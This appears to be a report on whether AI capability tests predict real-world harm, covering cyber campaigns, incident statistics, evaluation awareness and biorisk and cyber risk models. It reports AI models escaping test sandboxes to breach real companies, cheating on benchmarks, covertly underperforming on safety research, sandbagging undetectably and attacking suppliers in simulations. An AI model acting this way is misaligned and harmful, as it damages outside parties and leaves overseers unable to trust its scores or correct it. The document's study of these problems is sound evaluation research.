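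Tests of models working alone would probably not have forecast this campaign. AISI later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about the same time, could reach 80% reliability only on cyber tasks that take an expert up to 16 minutes. No model finished The Last Ones until seven months after the campaign. Experts had thought attacks this automated were another 12 to 18 months away, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025).

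The scores weren't necessarily wrong, because they measured what the model could do under different conditions. AISI gave the model simple tools, a deliberately small budget and no human help. GTG-1002 built its own software around Claude, chose the targets, divided the work into small pieces and approved the major decisions. A model that can reliably do 16 minutes of expert work may be very useful to people who can divide an attack into many 16-minute jobs. The group also had many targets. If each of 30 targets had an independent 5% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be 79%. A model that fails 95% of the time would therefore score poorly in a test but could still be useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which target is breached.

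During an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that the models obtained solutions to the test problems. According to The Conversation, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI knew of it.

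OpenAI was still testing the new models, so the nearest finished scores were those of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which had solved 120 ExploitGym instances and finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator could reasonably have forecast from these results that a stronger successor would be able to break into a real company's systems. But nobody could have forecast from them that the models would attack a company that no one had told them to attack. The break-in also spoiled the measurement, because a score obtained by stealing the answers doesn't show how many of the problems a model can solve, although the theft was itself better evidence of cyber ability than the score would have been.

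Anthropic then searched its own test records and disclosed three further cases. Claude models had been working in a supplier's test environment that was supposed to be sealed but was connected to the internet, and their instructions described it as an offline simulation. One model took login details and data from a real company's database. Another published malicious software that a real security firm downloaded and ran. The third, the most advanced, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. By November, four Claude versions had reportedly breached outside systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

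AISI's results from April and May had already shown that a Claude model could take over a weakly defended test network, so it isn't surprising that Claude models could do similar things to real networks. The results didn't indicate whether a test environment would be sealed properly, or what a model would do if it mistook a real company for part of the exercise.

In each case the AI broke into real systems rather than ones built for a test, which is evidence against the view that cyber tests measure only skill at puzzles. But these cases came to light because something went wrong, so they include only successful attacks. Without failed attacks for comparison, researchers can't calculate whether test scores correlate with success, however many such cases they collect.

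### Three cases in 141,000 runs

Anthropic's review found three cases in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That is a fair estimate of how often Anthropic's testing, as the company organised it, led to such a case. The rate can't be used to estimate how likely a Claude model is to attack a real system when it can, because a model in a properly sealed environment can't reach one even if it tries.

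The right denominator for that question is the number of runs that could reach real systems. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number. Only the first row uses Anthropic's figure, and the other rows use illustrative ones.

| Runs that could reach real systems | Rate with three cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 | 0.002% | 0.0004–0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06–0.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6–8.5% |
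| 10 | 30% | 7–65% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent. Runs in one faulty environment share the same fault and often the same task. Dividing the three cases by the number of runs also understates how often a run went wrong, because a single case can include several runs. The Conversation describes one case in which the model identified the system as real and carried on, "in some runs" after concluding that the company was part of the exercise.

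AISI has reported an incident in its own cyber testing, during an exercise with seven models and 122 runs in total. One affected run in 122 would be 0.8%, nearly 400 times the figure from Anthropic's review. These rates can't be used to compare how reckless the models were, because Anthropic searched a huge archive of mostly sealed tests, while AISI described a single exercise. Siddik likewise warns that the OpenAI and Anthropic reports don't establish how often such events recur.

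### Counting attempts by criminals and spies

Records of deliberate attacks occasionally include failed attempts. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that connects AI models to hacking tools. Its author said it was for authorised security testing, but attackers had been using it since at least August. The security company CrowdStrike found that one Chinese spying group had used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In another campaign, attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through a backup service, and investigators identified at least 162 compromised environments. If those totals are accurate, the success rates are at least 4.5% and 7%.

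Press reports of real attacks may not be reliable enough to test whether cyber scores predict them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* credits a spying group with breaching about 140 targets in 11 days, more than 15 times as many as another account of the same group. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes the backup compromise as giving access to all 2,250 customers, while IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the attackers only attempted to access that many. A researcher could therefore calculate very different success rates depending on which articles the numbers came from. The 162 compromises also aren't independent successes, because they all came through one supplier.

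The FBI's findings also show why the number of attacks may not rise with a model's cyber score. ARTEX can work with the leading American models, but attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and fairly capable and seemed to have no guardrails when the user described the work as security testing. A cheap model with a middling score might well be used in the most attacks.

The frontier scores may still be an early warning. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI found in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. If the gap stays that small, a high score by a restricted model suggests that attackers will be able to run a similarly capable model on their own computers within a year. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps.

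### Rising scores and recorded attacks

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. The estimate is based on few models, and only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded the trend.

Recorded attacks seem to have grown more slowly. The Conversation cites an IBM estimate that attacks using AI rose by more than 50% in 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The NCSC's figures cover attacks of every kind, and one year's total doesn't show a trend.

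A sixfold rise in task length and a 50% rise in attacks don't contradict each other. The number of breaches depends on how often people attack as well as how able they are:

breaches = attempts × share of attempts that succeed

A model's ability affects both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. Intent affects the first, defence affects the second, and access to a capable model can affect both. Suppose a gang uses AI agents to attack ten times as many companies as before, but succeeds half as often because the agents make more mistakes. It will breach five times as many companies, even though its success rate on a test of one break-in would be lower. A much better model might lead to few additional breaches for a while if its developer monitors it closely and the people who could misuse it have other priorities.

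Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He attributes the rise to old weaknesses that attackers can now exploit at far greater scale, not to new methods of attack. He also judges that China is the best placed to use AI against Britain's infrastructure and highly likely to have the intent. Cyber scores can help estimate how widely attackers could exploit old weaknesses, but his view of China's intent has to come from intelligence about China.

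### What incident data would allow a proper test

To compare scores with attacks, researchers would need a record of each campaign that includes:

- the model and version, with the scores it had before the attack and the tools and budget behind those scores;
- every system the attackers tried to enter, including those where they failed;
- which parts of the work people did;
- the safeguards on the model and the defences on each target;
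- the damage, as confirmed by the victim.

They would also need similar campaigns without AI for comparison, or they would credit the model with breaches that the attackers could have managed anyway.

Nobody currently has complete records of both how attackers use a model and what happens to their targets. A developer can see what people ask its model to do but often not what happened at the target, while the victim knows about the damage but may never learn which model was involved. When attackers run a downloaded model themselves, the developer may have no log of it. By November 2026 the British government was considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. According to ITPro, the duty might apply only to operators of essential services and not to AI companies. Without the developers' records, researchers would still struggle to match an incident with a score.

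Decoy systems, which attackers mistake for real targets, can supply some of the missing data on failed attacks because their owners see every attempt. Amazon's decoys recorded the activity of ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. Researchers could set up decoys at several levels of difficulty and check whether agents that use higher-scoring models get further. They would first have to identify the model each agent uses. Decoys also don't record what an agent achieves elsewhere, and Amazon couldn't verify the ARTEX agents' claims about what they had done to systems it didn't monitor.

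Researchers could also attack real networks with the owners' permission, as security testers have done for decades. This comes close to the predictive study that nobody is allowed to run in biology. AISI did something similar on a small scale when it used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform. It reported that the models helped uncover real weaknesses, including a mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI also plans to track how AI-assisted security tests perform on real systems.

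If enough companies volunteered, researchers could randomly assign a high-scoring or low-scoring model to attack each company's network, and publish their predictions beforehand. If one model would break into 60% of networks and the other 30%, testing about 42 companies per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies that volunteer are likely to be better defended than average, so researchers would also need to recruit companies with the neglected networks that attackers prefer.

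## Do scores hold when the model recognises the test?

Applicants for a typing job know they are taking a test, but this does little harm because they want the job and type as well as they can. An AI model may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this changes how the model acts, its score may no longer predict what it does outside the test, even when every item is relevant.

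A model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform, which makes it look less capable than it is. It can also cheat, for example by copying an answer it finds in the test environment, which may make it look more capable than it is. If the model only behaves better when observed, its capability score can still be accurate, but a test of its behaviour, such as how often it ignores warnings, will be misleading.

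A model can hold back or cheat without recognising that it is being tested. It might do less because a task looks harmful, or cheat on real work too. Evaluators therefore have to measure these two problems separately from whether the model recognised the test.

### How easily models recognise tests

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests included a public coding benchmark and a mathematics exam as well as tests of behaviour. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions.

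That result shows what the model can recognise when asked. To find out whether the model thinks about tests unprompted, the team searched its reasoning for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise the work. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test transcripts, depending on the group of tests. In up to 27% of samples from tests of behaviour, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. The team found no such reasoning in the capability tests.

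The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that when a model doesn't say it is being tested, this is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Beam's developers still count how often the model says so, because a high count suggests that a test is contrived.

OpenAI found that metagaming increased during training meant to make o3 and later models more capable. The increase appeared in capability tests and games as well as tests of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore be easy for its successor to recognise.

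### Cheating and the choice of scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

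| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same attempts. The Decoder points out that Sol ranks either below or far above Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, depending on which rule is used. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take that long, so METR would have had little data on long tasks even if Sol had not cheated.

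METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how much the model achieves within the rules. This can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success would overestimate the model's usefulness to someone whose problem has no hidden answer to find. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

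A developer should choose the rule for scoring stolen answers according to the claim it wants to make. A stolen answer shouldn't count as a solution in an ordinary programming test, but in a cyber evaluation the theft may demonstrate the skill that worries the testers, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Reporting solutions and cheating separately would preserve both pieces of information.

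METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. It warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The two lower estimates also depend on detecting the cheating, since an undetected attempt counts as an ordinary success. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

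### When a model does less than it can

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing less work on some safety research. The company's researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary steps first, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. To check, they built pairs of coding tasks with matching technical content. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, reports that they changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable.

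Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other version, a relative reduction of nearly 40%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Astra's gap was 5 percentage points after the researchers excluded its open refusals, and 4.7 after they also excluded cases where it mentioned withholding help in its reasoning. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when they excluded every case where Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning.

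That pattern suggests ethical doubts caused the drop, but it doesn't prove it, because the excluded cases may have differed in other ways. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers added an instruction to be careful and the gap grew by half. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence a release decision, though it couldn't rule out a motive that didn't appear in the reasoning.

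thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes several researchers on what this means. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that the model found the tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse openly. Neel Nanda replied to a similar suggestion that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. They disagree about how to judge the model, but the measurement problem is the same whatever its motive.

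Although these tests didn't measure dangerous capabilities, the same reaction could lower scores on tests of biological or cyber ability, which also require work that a cautious model may treat as harmful. If it lowered the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% by the same proportion as in OpenAI's experiment, the testers would record about 31%. A developer with a capability threshold of 40% would then wrongly conclude that the model was below it.

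Further elicitation can recover some hidden ability. OpenAI took the change that one training dataset had made to a model's weights and subtracted it from the finished Astra. According to IT之家, the model then completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap between the two versions disappeared. OpenAI couldn't conclude that the dataset had caused the problem, because subtracting weight changes isn't a normal way to train a model and other experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible.

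OpenAI could measure the problem because it had built a matching set of tasks on which Astra worked harder. Evaluators could do the same for some hazardous skills by posing the same technical problem in both a harmful and a harmless context. A lower score in the harmful context would suggest that the model may be holding back. Equal scores would be less informative, since a model might hold back in both. The method is also hard to use when the technical content makes the danger obvious, as a named pathogen may.

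A more serious possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which is often called sandbagging. OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag undetected when its testers pushed it to. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its system card that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The tests don't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but they weaken any argument that a low score must be accurate because the monitors found nothing suspicious.

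Thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model did slightly worse than before on some high-level biology tests, and worries about sandbagging. Chance or a change in refusals could also explain a small drop, and scores alone rarely show which explanation is right. If additional training or better prompts raise the score, the first score underestimated what the model can do. If they don't, the testers have more reason to trust the first score, but it is still only a lower bound on the model's capability.

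### Behaviour in tests and in real use

In the study of warnings mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they will be graded behaved worse when they knew they were being tested. OpenAI says this may be partly because of what a model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks the test rewards finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

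The scores were still useful for ranking models, but OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of models or the size of the gap, so it's hard to tell how much a developer could rely on the ranking.

Other evidence fits the usual expectation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness that it was being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed awareness and less common when they added it. Because the researchers changed awareness themselves, these experiments are better evidence that it affects behaviour than a simple comparison between aware and unaware cases.

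In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of other episodes. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. Scenarios that look like tests may also have more obvious dangers, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. But in one episode, a model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

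This kind of awareness may cause only a small error when it affects few episodes. If the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes, with a rate of 24% in those and 39% in the rest, the overall rate would be 36%, 3 points below the rate without suspicion. If it suspected a test in every episode, the test could understate the rate by 15 points.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Such behaviour could still be harmful, since Claude models have attacked real systems that their instructions described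 as a simulation. Awareness can raise or lower a behaviour score, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding a few points to every score.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial tests by using real conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. They sampled conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies in each category was the forecast, which the team checked by applying the same graders to the new model's real conversations after release.

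This predictive-validity study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The comparisons for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April 2026, after release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

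The study mainly compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made from real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4.

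Deployment simulation did better than Challenging Prompts, the older test, but by less than the headline percentages suggest. Three of the older test's six errors concerned extremist content, where it had found no violations by any of the models and so couldn't detect a change. Without that category, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes in all categories of prohibited content were included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

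The simulation predicted the direction of changes more accurately than the rates themselves. For example, it correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce more hateful content than GPT-5.2, but it predicted 25 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 39. Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a forecast of no change could have a high correlation.

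For GPT-5.4, the simulation didn't do better overall than that simple assumption. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. The evidence for an advantage over Challenging Prompts was also modest, with a p-value of 0.13 for the original forecasts and 0.047 after the revisions and later corrections. Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

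The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. The team estimates that its largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly.

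The simulated conversations solved much of the recognition problem. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agent tasks are harder to simulate because a model may call on tools hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in OpenAI employees' coding sessions. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of similar calls, a judging model mistook its imitations for the real thing 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent responses can still reveal a simulation.

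### What could carry over to dangerous capabilities

Deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, so its success doesn't show that tests of biological or cyber capability predict harm. Its outcomes are also graders' judgments of the model's replies, and the same graders produced the forecasts, so any consistent grading mistake would affect both and could go unnoticed. In biology, even a correct grade wouldn't show whether the user could carry out the advice in a laboratory.

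Evaluators could still adopt the design. A developer might collect tasks from authorised security testers who use its current model, with their consent, and have a new model attempt them before release. The developer would publish a forecast of how many tasks the new model will complete, then check it against the testers' later work with that model. Because the tasks would be real, the new model would be less likely to recognise that it was being tested. But the simulated tools would have to respond correctly. If a simulated network convincingly but wrongly reported that an attack had worked, the model would get credit for a skill it didn't have.

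Outside evaluators often have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Their forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That might be accurate enough for choosing what to investigate, but it would be weak support for a release decision about a severe harm.

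Rare events are a bigger obstacle. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and a single misuse could cause a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rate to account for this. This could help with dangerous requests that people already make, but not with those they will think to make only once a model can fulfil them.

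## From a test score to an estimate of risk

Even if a biology test could predict exactly how many science graduates would complete a laboratory task with the help of a new model, a government couldn't tell from that forecast alone how likely an epidemic was. It would also need to know how many people have the education and money to make a virus, how many of them want to, how many would fail for practical reasons, and what would happen after a release. GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, points out that a worrying test result doesn't show how much the overall risk has risen.

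Analysts try to supply the missing steps with a risk model. They break the path from a capability to a harm into stages, estimate a number for each stage, and multiply the numbers. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear power plants, where some of the numbers come from long records of how often components fail. There is no such record for a deliberate attack that has never happened, so analysts have to get most of the numbers from other sources.

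### Six numbers

Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI models one threat, in which a "lone wolf" (one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation) makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

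| Parameter | What the estimate rests on | What a capability test could add |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | Degree and wealth statistics | Nothing |
| Share able to make the virus in a working laboratory | Expert estimates and forecasts | An uplift trial on a similar task |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles | Past plots, error rates in other fields, forecasts | Experts' grades for written plans |
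| Share who would try in a given year | Past attacks, other rare violence, judgement | Nothing |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | Something, if models help find more dangerous viruses |
| Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics | Something, for the same reason |

He estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, other graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

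| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would also get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do both | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Attacks per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

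The two rows for "people able to do both" and "attacks per year" come from multiplying the others. Together the three groups would carry out about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20% and the deaths in such an epidemic at 2.5 million, so

0.0077 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15% a year

0.0015 × 2.5 million ≈ 3,800 deaths a year

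The first result matches the published estimate of 0.15%, which has a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The second is nearly double the published figure of 2,000 deaths.

The summary tables label the practical-obstacles row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the report gives almost the same figures as success rates. Treating them as success rates gives a total of about 98,000 people who could make and use a virus today, and treating them as shares stopped gives about 232,000. The published figure is 89,000, which fits success rates better.

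### Why the table and the simulation differ

Righetti gives each parameter a range rather than only a best guess. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The published figures are the medians of the results.

For deaths in an epidemic, he assumes a lognormal distribution with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Its median is 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics pull its average up to about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in his table is therefore close to the average, and multiplying it by the other table values gives more deaths than the median simulation. Rounding adds smaller differences. For example, the share of "others" who could make the virus is 0.1% in the summary tables, twice the figure in the body.

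"Expected deaths" normally means an average, but the estimate of 2,000 a year is a median. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, the published range of 146 to 35,000 implies an average of around 8,000 deaths a year, about four times the median. A health ministry that wants to compare this risk with the toll from other diseases should use the average.

### If a trial finds uplift

Righetti then estimates the risk if AI models crossed two thresholds. The first is crossed when a randomised trial shows that 10 more in every 100 science graduates can complete the whole laboratory process for a known virus within three months. The second is crossed when models help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9; in an earlier study, teams that had only the internet scored 3.5. With no new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15%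 to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000).

This reflects both the trial result and several other numbers that Righetti changes at the same time. Multiplying his table values shows how much each change contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
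| Biology doctorates' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Others' success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Science graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The trial result by itself accounts for about a third of the increase. The next two changes assume that a model good enough to help science graduates would also help people above and below them in skill, which seems likely, though the trial wouldn't show by how much. The last and largest change assumes that more people will attempt an attack once they know that AI has improved their chances. That may well be true, but a laboratory trial can't measure it. (A different order would give the later changes different shares, but changing only the science graduates' success rate always gives 0.47%.)

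The planning threshold has no visible effect on the numbers because the share who get past practical obstacles stays at 26%. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who can make a virus today are unusually capable, so they would also be fairly good at the practical side. If AI lets graduates of more ordinary ability reach that stage, they should succeed less often at the practical side. He assumes that help with planning roughly makes up the difference, which grades from a panel of judges could not confirm.

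Even the first change is simplified. A trial measures what volunteers achieve in three months, but many attackers would give up sooner. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that only about 32% of those who put in a month of work would continue for three. If only those who continued gained the 10 percentage points, the overall success rate would rise to 4.2% instead of 11%, and the first step in the table would reach 0.25% instead of 0.47%. On the other hand, some volunteers in a trial also lose interest, and attackers who persist for a year might gain more than 10 points. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models described earlier fell far short of this threshold, although its tasks were different and it lasted only eight weeks.

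### The number nobody can test

The share of people who would try is the hardest parameter to estimate. Righetti looked for past attackers with science degrees who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one, and arrived at about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also considered more common kinds of violence, such as plots to assassinate American presidents. Recorded plots occur at about 0.1 per million people a year, which he considered a plausible rate too. His estimate for science graduates is between the two, at 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3.

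Both comparisons depend on a public record that leaves out many failed and abandoned plots. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use ricin, a poison, is more than 30 times the official count. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a decade with few attacks may be followed by one with many. Righetti also surveyed experts and forecasters on this question. Some of their answers seemed so high that he suspected they had misunderstood it, and he gave the historical comparisons more weight.

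Because the model multiplies its parameters, a tenfold error in this one causes a tenfold error in that group's contribution to the result. Uncertainty about this parameter also limits how much a better capability test can help. For science graduates alone, if we treat Righetti's ranges as independent lognormal distributions, the top of the 90% range for the chance that they cause an epidemic is roughly 700 times the bottom. If a perfect trial measured their laboratory success rate exactly, the ratio would still be roughly 200.

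### From a benchmark to the model's inputs

Righetti defines his first threshold by the result of a trial. A developer who knows only that its AI answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly can't enter that score into Righetti's model, because the model has no way to convert it into a share of graduates who succeed. The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would make this conversion, but they have few trials to fit it to. Some researchers have instead asked experts to make the conversion, a method they call expert elicitation.

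In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for cybercrime. Their scenario has six parts: the number of criminal groups, how often they attack, three steps that have to succeed, and the financial damage. They studied only one part, the chance that a group already inside a large company's systems succeeds in developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

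The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, the cybersecurity test that Claude Mythos Preview would later complete. They ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one, which ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each puzzle in turn, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one its model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including a discussion and a chance to revise their estimates.

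The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. If the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the second range would multiply the expected losses by 1.6 to 2.6.

The experts behind these averages disagreed sharply. They worked in two groups, and Murray and colleagues list five final estimates for the fourth puzzle: 55%, 60% and 60% from one group, and 33% and 33% from the other. Members of the first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such a puzzle. Members of the second thought that puzzles are isolated problems, unlike the messy work of developing real malware, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model.

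Both groups saw the same benchmark result but disagreed about its content validity, or how closely the puzzle resembles the criminals' work. The elicitation turned their judgements into percentages but gave no evidence about what criminals achieve with better models. Murray and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and they argue that researchers should narrow it with more direct evidence, such as uplift studies, because writing more puzzles of this kind won't help.

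Several features of the workshop also make the numbers fragile:

- Only seven experts answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood it.
- The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some experts felt a pull to raise their estimate each time.
- Experts made different assumptions about the company's defences, and about whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once.
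- Discussion moved people a long way. One expert went from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle after hearing colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%.

The mapping has also reached its upper limit. A model that completes every Cybench task gets an estimate of 40–65%, and so does any stronger model.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) later extended the method to whole attacks. Analysts choose a benchmark task as the indicator for each parameter. Experts then estimate the parameter at five levels of capability, first alone and again after discussion, and state how confident they are. The paper describes expert judgement as an intermediate step and calculating risk directly from capabilities as preferable.

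*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, some of which depend on the values of others. Experts estimate the chance that attackers succeed at each stage if they succeeded at the previous one. The model therefore doesn't assume, as the earlier five-step example did, that the steps succeed or fail independently. It produces the expected annual losses caused by attackers with the best current AI, and by attackers whose AI scores as high as the chosen benchmarks can measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, and includes a catalogue of cyber benchmarks with notes on how each could help assess risk. The catalogue makes it easier to choose an indicator, but analysts still need to know how much the risk changes with the score.

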